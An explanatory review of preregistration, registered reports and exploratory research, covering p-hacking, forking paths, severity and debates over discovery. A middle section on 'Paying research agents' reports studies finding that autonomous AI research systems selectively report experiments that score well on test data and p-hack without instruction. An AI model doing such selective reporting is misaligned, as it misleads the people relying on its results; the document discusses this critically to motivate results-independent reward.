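# Exploratory research under preregistration and results-blind review, in human science and in AI research agents

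## Preregistration, registered reports and judging research before its results

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analyses, with a date stamp, before anyone has collected or seen the data. A registered report is a journal article that reviewers judge on its question and methods, and that the journal provisionally accepts, before the results exist. This is one form of results-blind review, in which reviewers judge a study without knowing its results. Psychology and neuroscience journals began offering registered reports in 2013. More than 300 journals have since adopted the format, some only for a single special issue, according to the Center for Open Science's online guide, *Registered Reports*.

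Both practices arose from problems with positive results, meaning results that support the hypothesis under test. Journals prefer them, which gives researchers, whose careers depend on publications, reason to prefer them too. Ellis (2022), in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, cites a sample of 2,434 papers from 20 fields, in which 70.2% to 91.5% of papers, depending on the field, reported support for their hypothesis. Ellis gives two reasons to doubt that these rates come from scientists being good at predicting results. First, large replication projects, which repeat published experiments with new data, find a significant effect in the original direction only about half the time. Second, scientists who nearly always predicted correctly would be taking too few risks.

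Some of the excess comes from publication bias, in which studies never appear because authors shelve their null results or editors reject them. Some arises within published studies. In p-hacking, a researcher tries several analyses and reports the one that gives a statistically significant result. In HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"), a researcher finds a pattern in the data and then presents it as a prediction made beforehand. HARKing hides p-hacking, because a reader who sees one prediction and one successful test has no reason to ask how many others there were.

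### The arithmetic of searching

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so a single planned test will give a significant result 5% of the time even when the null hypothesis is true.

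Now suppose a researcher runs twenty independent tests, and the null hypothesis is true in every one. Each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all twenty find nothing is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, and so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

If a researcher runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. If the published article reports only a positive result, readers can't tell that the other tests were run.

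Real analyses of a single dataset overlap, so the tests are not independent and the error rate climbs more slowly than this, but it still climbs. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) generated 15,000 random samples containing no effect and measured how often common liberties in collecting and analyzing data produced a false positive. Measuring two correlated outcomes, and testing each one and their average, produced a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests. Collecting ten more observations per group whenever the first test was not significant gave 7.7%. Freedom over whether and how to include gender in the analysis gave 11.7%, and freedom to drop one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. Combining all four liberties gave 60.7%.

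Simmons and colleagues also produced a false positive with live participants. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth and their fathers' ages. Every number in the write-up was accurate, but the analysis, which controlled for father's age, indicated that listening to the Beatles song had made people nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040).

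### One honest test can mislead too

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that even a researcher who runs only one test can have a multiple comparisons problem. This version of the problem is more unsettling because it requires no misconduct, or even any awareness of having searched.

Their argument starts from the definition of a p-value, which describes what would happen over many hypothetical repetitions of the study, with different data each time. The 5% false-positive guarantee therefore holds only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data had looked like. If the researcher settles the analysis choices φ (whom to exclude, what to control for, which comparison to make) before seeing the data y, the test statistic is T(y; φ) and the guarantee holds. If the choices depend on the data, the statistic is T(y; φ(y)) and the guarantee fails. Because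 the researcher sees only one dataset, they never see the tests that other data would have led them to run.

Gelman and Loken illustrate this with an invented study of whether context affects how Democrats and Republicans do on a short maths test, with questions about either health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the hypothesis, since men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, since women might be more sensitive to context. Suppose an analyst sees a bigger gap among men and runs one test, on the men. The same analyst would have tested the women if their gap had been bigger, so with two groups of equal size and no real effect, the chance of a significant result is 1 − 0.95², or 9.8%. That figure accounts only for the choice between men and women. The analyst must also decide where to divide a seven-point scale of party identification and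 how to treat independents.

Researchers who faced this criticism tended to reply that they had held their hypothesis all along. Two psychologists, Beall and Tracy, had reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink, and said they had set out to test exactly that. Gelman and Loken believe them, but one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. A pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy counted days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days, while a very similar study, in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. Once researchers have seen the data, either choice can look like the only sensible one.

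Gelman and Loken themselves say that multiplicity is not a huge problem where real effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. It becomes a problem when effects are small and data are noisy.

### What preregistration fixes

Preregistration settles φ before y is available, but it can allow for more than one analysis path. The Center for Open Science advises authors whose later analyses depend on earlier results to register a decision tree that specifies which analysis to run after each possible result. The researcher must also work out the error rate of the whole tree. For example, a registered rule to test whichever sex shows the larger gap would still produce false positives 9.8% of the time unless the researcher tightened the significance threshold.

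Preregistration alone cannot change what journals want, so a researcher with an exemplary plan and a null result may still find no one to publish it. There is also no requirement that anyone check the plan. Most clinical trial registries do not peer-review protocols, which leaves room for vague ones, and the Center for Open Science cites a finding that only one in three reviewers of clinical research compares the protocol with the finished manuscript.

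### The two stages of a registered report

Registered reports address both gaps by moving peer review and the decision to publish to before the data exist. At stage 1, the authors submit an introduction, detailed methods, an analysis plan and any pilot results. Reviewers criticise the design while the authors can still change it. A final stage 1 decision takes about nine weeks on average, not counting the time authors spend on revisions. If the plan passes, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, which commits it to publish whatever the results. This commitment holds provided the authors follow the approved protocol and draw conclusions that the evidence supports. The authors then register the protocol, collect the data and submit a stage 2 manuscript.

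Stage 1 asks a good deal of a reviewer, who has no results to lean on. PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Reviewers*, written for a free, researcher-run platform that reviews such articles independently of journals, sets out five criteria. In substance, the reviewer must be able to judge:

- whether the research question is scientifically valid and precise enough to answer
- whether the hypotheses, if there are any, are plausible and follow from the question or the theory
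- whether the design and analysis are sound and feasible, including whether the sample is large enough
- whether the protocol is detailed enough for another team to repeat the study closely, and to rule out undisclosed flexibility
- whether the authors have planned checks that will show if the data can answer the question at all

The checks in the last item must be "outcome-neutral", meaning independent of the main hypothesis. A typical one is a positive control, a condition in which a well-established effect should appear. Without it, a null result might mean either that the hypothesis is wrong or that the apparatus was broken, and a journal that has promised to publish whatever the result needs a way to distinguish the two.

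The criteria at PCI Registered Reports are looser than the format's reputation suggests. Authors don't need a hypothesis and can propose simply to measure or estimate something. Instead of specifying an exact analysis, they can specify a procedure in which an analyst works on blinded data. The decision does not depend on the question's novelty or importance. However, the protocol must connect the question to the analysis, and the analysis to what each possible outcome would mean.

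At stage 2, reviewers check the finished manuscript against the approved one. The rationale and hypotheses must be the same, and the authors must have followed the registered procedures and, with rare exceptions, reported every registered analysis. Reviewers may not reopen debate about theory or methods. A manuscript can still be rejected, for instance because a crucial positive control failed, but not because the result is null. Authors may add unregistered analyses if they put them under a separate heading, justify them and include suitable caveats.

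A few journals offer a lighter kind of results-blind review, in which the authors finish the study but withhold the results from the reviewers. This removes the reviewers' bias towards positive findings but does not prevent p-hacking, because the authors have seen the data.

In-principle acceptance matters mostly because it changes authors' incentives. The Center for Open Science quotes Chris Chambers, a Cardiff University psychologist who chairs the registered reports steering committee, describing the change as one "from producing the most beautiful story to the most accurate one". In psychology, about 96% of ordinary articles support their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports, though authors may also be choosing registered reports for riskier ideas.

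### Paying research agents

The same reasoning now applies to research agents, which are AI systems that propose, run and report studies with little or no human direction. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls such a system an "AI scientist" that generates hypotheses, plans experiments and carries out the whole workflow in a closed loop.

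Agents respond to rewards rather than career incentives. The reward may be a score that decides which experiments go into the paper, or a training signal that makes some behaviour more likely. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In both, the mechanism for choosing which experiments to report had access to test results and favoured experiments that scored well on the test data, even when their training or validation results were weak. Selective reporting was therefore part of how these systems worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites evidence that autonomous systems frequently p-hack without human instruction.

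Rewarding positive results rewards real discoveries and chance findings from repeated searching equally, because the two look alike when the reward is given. Agents can search much more than people can. Twenty analyses might take a person an afternoon, while an agent can run a hundred. With a hundred independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is above 99%.

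This is why there is interest in results-independent reward, meaning credit, publication or a training signal that does not depend on whether the result was positive. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI scientists register their hypotheses in a machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test begins. It also calls for journals that accept negative results and for norms that count documented failure as a contribution, partly because such records would help to train better systems. Tomašev and colleagues give waste as a further reason. Agents built on similar models are likely to produce similar ideas, so if one does not report a dead end, others will spend resources on it. They also expect that agents may turn to safe, incremental work if failures that use a lot of resources earn no reward.

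Tomašev and colleagues warn that subsidizing negative findings encourages people to overproduce them, even to run meaningless experiments only to collect the fee. A reward that ignores the outcome therefore needs another basis, which could be the quality of the question and the plan, as in registered reports. This requires reviewers who can judge that quality well. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) points out that an automated reviewer may reward an unsound paper that looks rigorous and mark down an uncertain proposal whose promise takes contextual judgment to see.

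Registered reports also require a plan that reviewers can judge. The Center for Open Science accepts that the model "need not apply" where an approach is not hypothesis-driven. That is a reasonable limit for a publishing format, but it leaves out a good deal of science, including the exploratory research that supplies many of the hypotheses. If credit goes to studies that reviewers can approve in advance, it is unclear what happens to work whose hypothesis, outcome or analysis nobody can state beforehand.

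## What makes research exploratory

Such work is usually called exploratory research, but the term has at least three established meanings. In debates over replication, it refers to statistical analyses that researchers did not plan before seeing the data. In an older use, statisticians mean looking at data without testing anything. Historians and philosophers of science apply it to experiments in fields whose basic concepts are still unsettled. These meanings overlap less than one might expect, which is a problem for any journal or funder that wants separate rules for exploratory and confirmatory studies.

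### Three definitions

In *An agenda for purely confirmatory research*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2012) complained that psychologists almost never commit to a method of analysis before they see their data, which leaves room for p-hacking. Under the resulting definition, an analysis is confirmatory if the researcher fixed the hypothesis and the statistical test before seeing the data, and exploratory otherwise. When a researcher tests a hypothesis on the data that inspired it, the p-value loses its usual meaning, and Wagenmakers and colleagues call the statistics "wonky". They allow such analyses but object when researchers present them as tests.

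The older use comes from the statistician John Tukey, who named exploratory data analysis. The philosopher Uljana Feest and the metascience researcher Berna Devezer compare his approach with the 2012 definition in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research* (2026). By their account, Tukey wanted analysts to examine data thoroughly with graphs and numerical summaries, without significance tests or any other use of probability, to find questions and learn how to run and analyse the next experiment. He warned them not to mistake the structures they found for laws of nature, and he agreed that confirmation needs a hypothesis stated clearly beforehand. But someone who runs fifty unplanned significance tests is exploring by the 2012 definition without following Tukey's approach.

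Both of these start once the data exist. The historian of science Friedrich Steinle, writing in 1997, looked at how researchers produce the data. He wrote that in theory-driven experiments researchers have quite specific expectations about the possible outcomes, while in exploratory experiments they systematically vary the conditions to find regularities. They often work this way when they have no theory and don't know whether the existing concepts fit, and the result can be a new set of concepts for a whole field. Later philosophers found Steinle's contrast too sharp, because some clearly exploratory experiments rely on a good deal of theory, including theory about the thing being studied.

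### Objections to the 2012 definition

Feest and Devezer build on Steinle, and they have three objections to the definition in Wagenmakers and colleagues.

First, it defines exploration only by the lack of a prior hypothesis. This implies that researchers get their new hypotheses from the data alone, and it doesn't obviously cover researchers who already have a theory when they explore.

They also object that the definition makes invalid statistics acceptable as long as they carry the right label. They say that nobody has shown why misusing a test should lead to discoveries, and that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan or supplies. An earlier article, *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021), likewise argues that a researcher who repeatedly misuses statistics can draw endless patterns from one dataset. Most of them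 will be what the statistician I. J. Good called a "kinkus", a pattern with almost no prior chance of having an explanation.

The third objection concerns selective reporting. Exploring ordinarily means looking thoroughly, but it wouldn't have to be thorough if picking out the striking results counted as exploration. Feest and Devezer read Tukey as wanting analysts to describe recurring baseline effects and non-significant patterns as well as surprises.

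One could accept most of this and still keep the 2012 rule, because Wagenmakers and colleagues wanted to stop bad confirmation, and a rule can do that without describing good exploration. Feest and Devezer anticipate this reply. They grant that people may use the word "exploratory" as they like, but argue that the narrow use does harm. Data left over from a hypothesis test depend on that hypothesis, because the researcher chose the conditions and measures to test it. If the hypothesis was poor, the data may have little to do with the subject, and reanalysis can't supply conditions that nobody ran. This is a good reason not to rely on leftover data for new ideas, but it has no bearing on whether to believe a p-value from such a reanalysis.

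The statistician Andrew Gelman also wanted standards for exploration. In *Thinking more seriously about the design of exploratory studies* (2016), he complains that the label "exploratory" lets weak studies escape criticism ("It's just exploratory, right? Anything goes!"). He advises researchers to measure precisely and repeatedly, measure many different things, use continuous scales where possible, and read open-ended survey answers alongside the numbers. He says that labelling a study honestly does not help if its data are too noisy to learn from.

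### Two marks and four kinds of modelling

In Feest and Devezer's own account, exploration has two features. One is systematic variation: researchers change the conditions of an experiment, or the parameters of a model, to map what happens. The other is conceptual openness: nobody yet knows how far the existing concepts apply. Researchers can start with concepts and still be open in this sense. For example, someone looking for food in an unfamiliar place already has a concept of food and some idea of how it looks and smells, but may come back with a wider notion of what is edible.

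Psychologists have plenty of room to explore their concepts. Feest and Devezer cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in 1978 that the field's concepts are "open", partly because researchers can always add to the list of indicators for a trait, and partly because each indicator is only probabilistically linked to it. Meehl expected concepts and measuring tools to change together. For example, a researcher who improves a test of anxiety may also end up with a different idea of what anxiety is. This kind of exploration takes place over many studies, so a single article rarely contains all of it.

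Feest and Devezer extend the idea to mathematical and computer models, which can be exploratory in four related senses:

- **Theoretical exploration** works out the implications of a theory that already has a clear formal structure, and so produces predictions to test.
- **Conceptual exploration** turns hazy assumptions into explicit ones, which the modeller can then alter to see how much depends on them.
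- **Data exploration** examines how the design of an experiment shapes the data it yields, and needs little or no formal theory.
- **Modal exploration** finds out what is possible, and what is inevitable, under different assumptions or starting conditions.

They give a model of science as an example of exploring what is possible. Devezer and other colleagues varied the research strategies, noise and statistical methods in the model to see how these affected the reproducibility of results and the speed of discovery.

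Modelling also shows that the same work can be both exploration and testing. Suppose a modeller predicts that a simulated crowd panics because of one assumption about how people copy each other. The modeller changes the assumption, reruns the simulation and sees whether the panic disappears. This tests a hypothesis about the model that was fixed in advance. But it is still exploratory research about real crowds, because the simulation can't show whether real people copy each other that way.

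Feest and Devezer call conceptual openness a necessary ingredient of exploration, but they conclude that exploratory research can also take place against a background of strong theory. It is therefore unclear whether a study needs both marks to count as exploratory.

### Can data test the hypothesis they suggested?

The 2012 definition gets its force from an argument about evidence. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

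1. Data support a hypothesis only if they could have counted against it.
2. A researcher who takes a hypothesis from a pattern in the data chose it because it fits them. With different data, the researcher would have chosen a different hypothesis.
3. Those data therefore could not have counted against the hypothesis, and it is circular to use them as a test.
4. Readers of a finished article can't tell whether the hypothesis came from the data.
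5. A hypothesis that someone recorded before the data existed can't have come from them.

Readers should give full weight only to hypotheses and analyses recorded in advance, and treat the rest as tentative. Wagenmakers and colleagues expressed the core idea as a statistical law that "the data may be used only once" in hypothesis testing.

Devezer and colleagues argue that using the same data twice does not in itself invalidate a test. The one-sample t-test, which compares a sample's mean with a fixed value, uses the data once to calculate the mean and again to estimate how much individual values vary. It is valid because the distribution of its statistic accounts for both uses. Researchers who draw a hypothesis from the data they test it on can likewise account for the reuse by calculating error rates conditional on what they did with the data beforehand.

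One of their examples concerns the difference between two group means. Let Z be the standardised difference, which follows a standard normal distribution if the groups don't really differ. A researcher who predicts that group 1 will score higher, and tests at the 5% level, rejects the null hypothesis when Z is above 1.645. Now suppose the researcher looks first and predicts whichever direction the data show. A difference of more than 1.645 either way now counts as a success, and this happens 10% of the time. To correct for the look, the researcher needs a threshold z* such that

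P(Z > z* | Z > 0) = 2 × P(Z > z*) = 0.05,

which gives z* = 1.96. The test is then valid even though the hypothesis came from the data.

Devezer and colleagues checked this kind of result by simulating a million repetitions of each test. Tests that took the direction of the hypothesis from the data, and corrected for it, kept the stated error rate. Without the correction, the same tests had double that rate at ordinary significance thresholds. Tests that strictly followed a preregistered plan also gave too many false positives when the plan wrongly assumed that the data were normally distributed. Preregistration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid test, and Devezer and colleagues conclude that validity depends on whether the statistics are right, whatever order the steps were done in.

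The mathematics is sound, but the correction depends on knowing the rule by which the researcher chose the hypothesis. A simple rule, such as "predict whichever group scored higher", is easy to write down. But few people who have browsed through plots and changed their minds along the way could say what they would have tested if the data had been different, which was Gelman and Loken's point about forking paths. Devezer and colleagues accept that this problem goes beyond statistics, and they mention other approaches, such as multiverse analysis, in which researchers run many reasonable versions of an analysis and compare the results.

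### Inspired by the data, or built from them

*Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests* (Rubin and Donkin, 2022) focuses on what it means for a hypothesis to "come from" the data. Rubin and Donkin accept what philosophers call the use novelty principle, that a result cannot support a hypothesis if the reasoning for that hypothesis already uses the result. They describe two ways in which a hypothesis formed after seeing the data can still satisfy this principle.

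In one case, a researcher uses a first result to fill in a detail that a theory left open. The researcher then deduces a further prediction from the completed theory and checks it against a separate result in the same dataset. In the other case, the result prompts the researcher to look again at existing theory, and the hypothesis turns out to follow from that theory without using the result as a premise. Rubin and Donkin say readers can check this by reading the argument, without needing a date stamp.

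They claim only that some unplanned tests are more convincing than planned ones, not that they usually are. They also concede that a researcher can nearly always construct a theory that predicts a result already known. To address this, they propose comparing explanations and giving less credit to a theory that could have predicted any result.

Szollosi and Donkin (2021), in *Arrested Theory Development*, go further and call the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research misguided. They argue that psychology's replication problems have more to do with an abundance of flexible theories than with researchers blurring the two categories. A good theory is "hard to vary", meaning that it explains what it is meant to explain and its supporters can't easily adapt it to explain something else. In Gelman and Loken's invented maths test, for example, a theory might fit an effect among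 men and an effect among women equally well, so neither test could count much against it. Preregistering one of the tests would control the error rate but leave the theory just as flexible.

Still, many of the fields where p-hacking is a worry have few stiff theories, and readers need some way to judge results in the meantime. Checking the published reasoning also doesn't reveal how many other results the researcher looked at. Someone could examine thirty outcomes, find a respectable theory for the one that was significant, and publish a deduction with no circular step.

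### The reply from severe testing

One can grant much of this and still defend preregistration. The best defence uses the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severity. A hypothesis has passed a severe test if the method would very probably have produced results that fit it less well had it been false. Severity depends on the whole procedure, including how the researcher found the result. If a search often turns up impressive results by chance, it gives little support to any of them.

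Searching doesn't always have this effect. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, gives the example of police searching a whole database for a DNA match. They have no suspect until the search finds one, yet a match is strong evidence if false matches are extremely rare. Suppose that each comparison has a one in a billion chance of a false match and the database holds a million innocent people. The chance of any false match is then about one in a thousand. Mayo also once hunted for a tail fin that fitted a dent in her 1976 Camaro, to work out what sort of car had hit it. She got the hypothesis from the dent, but the dent was still a good test of it, because hardly anything else could have made that shape.

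Mayo denies that a hypothesis must come before its evidence, but she still holds that p-hacking and cherry-picking destroy the guarantees of a significance test. Unlike a rule about timing, her view explains why timing matters in some searches and not in others.

In *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* (Lakens, 2019), the psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that the purpose of preregistration is to let other people judge how severe a test was. He points out that a researcher with a perfect memory could avoid bias just by making a mental note of the plan. Severity is "in principle unrelated" to whether anyone preregistered the test, though in practice the two tend to go together.

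Lakens illustrates this with an invented case. Some researchers preregister a test for a straight-line relationship and don't find one, but a curve fits the data well. A reviewer has unpublished data from several studies that show the same curve, and reasonably regards the unplanned result as well tested. The reviewer then obtains the raw data and learns that the researchers analysed them in batches of four, stopped earlier than planned, and found a significant curve for only one of the eight versions of the outcome measure in the dataset. The reviewer reasonably changes their mind. The argument for the curve is the same, but the reviewer now knows how the researchers got there, which Rubin and Donkin's check on the published reasoning would miss.

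Not everyone thinks such information should count. Under the likelihood principle, which many Bayesian statisticians accept, the evidence in a dataset depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis, so a hypothesis formed after seeing the data gets the same support as one stated in advance. Mayo quotes the statistician Richard Royall, a defender of the principle, who holds that the chance of misleading evidence is relevant when planning a study but not when interpreting it. On this view, error rates are no reason to discount a hypothesis because it was formed after the data were seen.

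Mark Rubin has since replied to Lakens on two fronts. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, notes that Karl Popper, whom Lakens also invokes, measured severity differently. Popper's measure is

p(e | h, b) / p(e | b),

or how much more probable the evidence e is given the hypothesis h and background knowledge b than given the background knowledge alone. How the researcher came to choose h doesn't enter into it. Rubin's other point is aimed at Mayo's version. If a preregistered plan allows researchers to depart from it when the data seem to require this, nobody knows how often they would do so in repeated studies, and so nobody knows the error rate.

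The second point is a fair objection to open-ended permission to deviate. Devezer and colleagues cite a study of 16 preregistered psychology articles that found frequent departures from the plan. But a registered plan at least lets readers see a departure and ask what prompted it, which they can't do without one.

### Four test cases

The table compares the 2012 definition with Feest and Devezer's two marks by applying them to four studies.

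| Study | Exploratory for Wagenmakers and colleagues? | Exploratory for Feest and Devezer? | What the strength of the evidence depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correlation found after 200 looks | Yes | No, if the search is all there is | Correcting for all 200 looks |
| A hypothesis derived from established theory after the data are in | Yes | No, if the concepts are settled | How tightly the theory fixes the prediction and analysis |
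| A mapping study with no hypothesis | Yes | Yes, if the concepts are open | Precision and coverage; there is no test |
| A scan of 500 settings, all listed in advance | No | Yes, if the concepts are open | Correcting for all 500 tests |

In the first example, the correlation might have a p-value of 0.01. If none of the 200 pairs of variables is really related, about two of them will have a p-value that low by chance. Keeping the chance of even one false positive to 5% would take a threshold of 0.05/200, or 0.00025. Rubin and Donkin doubt that researchers need such corrections, because researchers usually care about one particular hypothesis and not about the joint claim that all 200 effects are absent. Here, though, the researcher cares about this correlation only because it was the strongest of the 200. Feest and Devezer would not count the search as exploration merely because it was unplanned,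 since nobody varied anything or questioned a concept. Tukey would hardly have recognised it as exploration either.

The 2012 definition treats the theory-derived hypothesis and the correlation alike, because both came after the data. But they can differ greatly in strength as evidence. If the theory permits only one prediction and one sensible way to measure it, the researcher had little room to pick and choose, and Lakens accepts that preregistration adds little in such cases. If the theory is loose and the dataset large, deriving the hypothesis may be just one of many attempts to find a pattern in the data.

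In the mapping study, a researcher might measure how quickly people read at every combination of ten type sizes and ten levels of contrast. This is exploratory under one definition because it has no prior hypothesis, and under the other because it varies conditions systematically. Feest and Devezer would also want some doubt about the concepts, such as whether "legibility" is one thing or several. The p-value problem doesn't arise, because the researcher isn't testing anything. The researcher can plan every measurement in advance, so a study with no hypothesis can still have a complete preregistration.

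The scan of 500 settings is confirmatory by the 2012 definition because the list of settings and the test for each were fixed beforehand. The plan still has to correct for the number of tests, which here means a significance threshold of about 0.0001. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* separates the theoretical predictions that people register, which make a theory falsifiable, from the analysis plans they register, which control false positives. The scan could have an excellent analysis plan but test no theory, because it may not include a theoretical prediction.

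### Sorting claims instead of studies

The two definitions agree on only one of the four cases, and neither sorts them by the strength of the evidence. A rule based on timing would classify the lucky correlation, the tight theoretical derivation and the careful map as exploratory. It would classify the scan as confirmatory even if nobody had corrected for its 500 tests. Sorting by Feest and Devezer's marks would be worse, because the lucky correlation isn't exploratory by their account, so a system with only two categories would classify it as confirmatory.

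Part of the trouble is that the labels "confirmatory" and "exploratory" combine several questions. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* distinguishes two: how much theory went into a study, and what the researchers did to ensure that the result would replicate or generalise. Devezer and colleagues find three readings of the distinction in the reform literature. "Confirmatory" can mean that an analysis uses formal tests, that researchers preregistered it, or that its error rates are correct. The 200 uncorrected correlations are confirmatory under the first reading and exploratory under the other two.

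Some researchers still find the distinction worth keeping. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) urges people who study statistical methods to acknowledge it, and to preregister especially studies with confirmatory parts. The word "parts" allows for a single study to contain both exploratory and confirmatory work.

The most workable definitions apply "confirmatory" to a claim in relation to some data, and "exploratory" to an activity. A claim is confirmatory if someone fixed it in advance and the data played no part in producing it. Exploratory research is the search for patterns, concepts, methods or hypotheses that nobody has fixed yet. A scan of 500 settings can be an exploratory search and still give confirmatory answers about those settings, provided the plan corrects for the number of settings tested. A curve that someone notices while looking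 through the results is a candidate finding, meaning a result put forward for a later test.

One drawback is that a hypothesis that follows strictly from established theory can't be labeled confirmatory if nobody wrote it down before the data were in, even when the evidence for it is good. A journal can reduce this problem by letting authors argue that an unplanned test was severe. It then needs reviewers who can tell a strict derivation from one made to fit the data, and in registered reports they would have to make that judgment after seeing the results.

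## The argument that results-blind review suits testing but not discovery

Scientists objected almost at once that registered reports would leave too little room for discovery. In June 2013 the psychologists Chris Chambers and Marcus Munafò published an open letter in the *Guardian*, backed by more than 80 signatories, that urged journals to accept studies based on their design. A month later the cognitive neuroscientist Sophie Scott replied that scientists should resist the idea. In 2016 Susan Goldin-Meadow, then president of the Association for Psychological Science, wrote that preregistration had at first given her "a moment of panic", and that she had come to see its uses but still worried about its effect on discovery. The dispute resumed in November 2018, when researchers who build mathematical models of the mind argued at a conference in New Orleans, and then on Twitter, over whether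 preregistration was useful to them.

None of these critics sets out the whole case step by step. Put together, it has five premises:

1. A reviewer who can't see the results has to judge the question, the prediction and the plan. Scott (2013), in *The pre-registration of study designs will constrain the scientific process*, expects such reviewers to lean on reputation, which would count against junior scientists.
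2. In discovery, each step depends on what the last one showed. In a comment on Goldin-Meadow's *Why Preregistration Makes Me Nervous*, the psychologist Paul Rozin wrote that most of his own work is exploratory and that he often changes his mind about what to look for.
3. So a plan written in advance is either too vague to constrain anyone or too elaborate to follow. Nobody in the debate puts this as a dilemma, but Danielle Navarro comes close in the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, which contrasts a few detailed registrations with a running record of how a model develops.
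4. The worth of a discovery lies largely in what the researchers found, and nobody can judge that beforehand. In a 2018 talk quoted on a statistics blog, in Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art*, the psychologist Richard Shiffrin argued that most progress comes from unexpected results.
5. If preregistered work carries more prestige, exploration loses standing. Scott thought this would follow from calling preregistration a "gold standard", and Goldin-Meadow, in *Preregistration, Replication, and Nonexperimental Studies*, warned against devaluing studies that don't fit the procedure.

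If all five are true, results-blind review suits testing and not discovery, and science will lose some discoveries as the practice spreads.

### Registered reports and plain preregistration

Steve Lindsay, then editor of *Psychological Science*, noted that some of Goldin-Meadow's worries were about registered reports and had little to do with preregistration itself. The Psychonomic Society's *Arguments for Preregistering Psychology Research* makes the same point about her and Shiffrin. Plain preregistration involves no reviewer and no promise to publish, so the argument's premises about what a reviewer can see and what a discovery will be worth don't apply to it. Every preregistered study that *Psychological Science* had published by then used plain preregistration.

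Lindsay thought preregistration would suit even field observation. He suggested that the young Jane Goodall might have registered a plan to go to Gombe and watch chimpanzees unobtrusively, with no planned measures or predictions. A plan this vague would constrain nothing, but Lindsay argued that it would remind Goodall, and tell her editors, that she hadn't gone in with a hypothesis. Labelling the work as exploratory in this way is a real but small benefit. Rozin replied that preregistering exploratory work wouldn't work at all.

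Lindsay conceded more about registered reports. He wrote under Goldin-Meadow's second column that submitting an exploratory study as one would probably not make much sense, because reviewers and editors would have too little basis for assessing it. This concession to the critics' premise about reviewers is significant because he supports the format.

Supporters more often reply that registered reports allow unplanned analyses as long as the authors label them. In *Why we need pre-registration* (2013), the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, who blogs as deevybee, wrote that one purpose of preregistration is to keep hypothesis-generating analyses apart from hypothesis-testing ones. On this view, the point was always to mark exploration, not to stop it. The Center for Open Science promises authors "complete flexibility to report serendipitous findings". Its October 2024 guidelines, which Springer's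 Discover journals use, also let authors add analyses that interim results suggest, provided they tell the editor. Chambers, who had edited more than 25 registered reports by 2016, said that the format did not bar exploration. He thought it might even be the only format in which authors could present exploration honestly instead of recasting it as a test.

He has a point about honesty, since an author with in-principle acceptance has little to gain from presenting an unexpected result as a prediction. But the reply assumes that the unplanned analysis is part of a planned study, and some kinds of discovery don't involve one.

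### Chance discovery

Sebastiaan Mathôt, a cognitive scientist, described on his blog, cogsci.nl, an experiment in which his team recorded people's eye movements while they looked at photographs of natural scenes. On half the trials, the scene changed depending on where the person was looking. The other half were control trials without this manipulation. The manipulation didn't have the predicted effect, but the team found an unexpected and statistically very reliable pattern in the control trials. Mathôt asked whether, under the logic of preregistration, they would be forbidden to look at it, or would have to run a new study in which they "predicted" what they had already found.

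The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic answered in Discover's *For preregistration in fundamental research* that the team had made two discoveries and should publish both. The failed prediction was informative because the researchers presumably had good reasons for making it. A registered report could have included both results, with publication of the null result guaranteed and the unexpected finding reported under its own heading. How far readers should trust the unexpected finding would depend on how many other patterns in the control trials would have drawn the team's attention.

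Mathôt wasn't fully persuaded. One preregistration protocol that readers sent him allowed exploratory analyses under a separate heading but told editors to make sure that authors didn't base their conclusions entirely on them. He thought it fair to call that discouragement. The drawback is that the most interesting finding in the article comes after a long account of a predicted effect that didn't appear. But although the finding is less prominent, the authors can still report it and follow it up in a second study.

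Chambers had a different answer, which Mathôt reports and calls compelling. He argued that chance finds are rare while false positives from flexible analysis are widespread, so journals should deal with the bigger problem first. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because one rare find can be worth more than hundreds of routine results. But defenders of registered reports don't really need it. Chance discoveries tend to come from studies designed for another purpose, so reviewers usually have a plan to assess. Of the three kinds of discovery considered here, chance discovery poses the least difficulty for registered reports.

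However, permission to report a surprise only helps researchers who notice it. The biologists Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested whether having a hypothesis makes people miss the obvious. They gave students a made-up dataset with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each person took on one day, in separate files for men and women. Plotting steps against body mass index revealed a picture of a waving gorilla. One group of students had to test three specific hypotheses about averages and correlations, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group was asked only what they concluded from the data.

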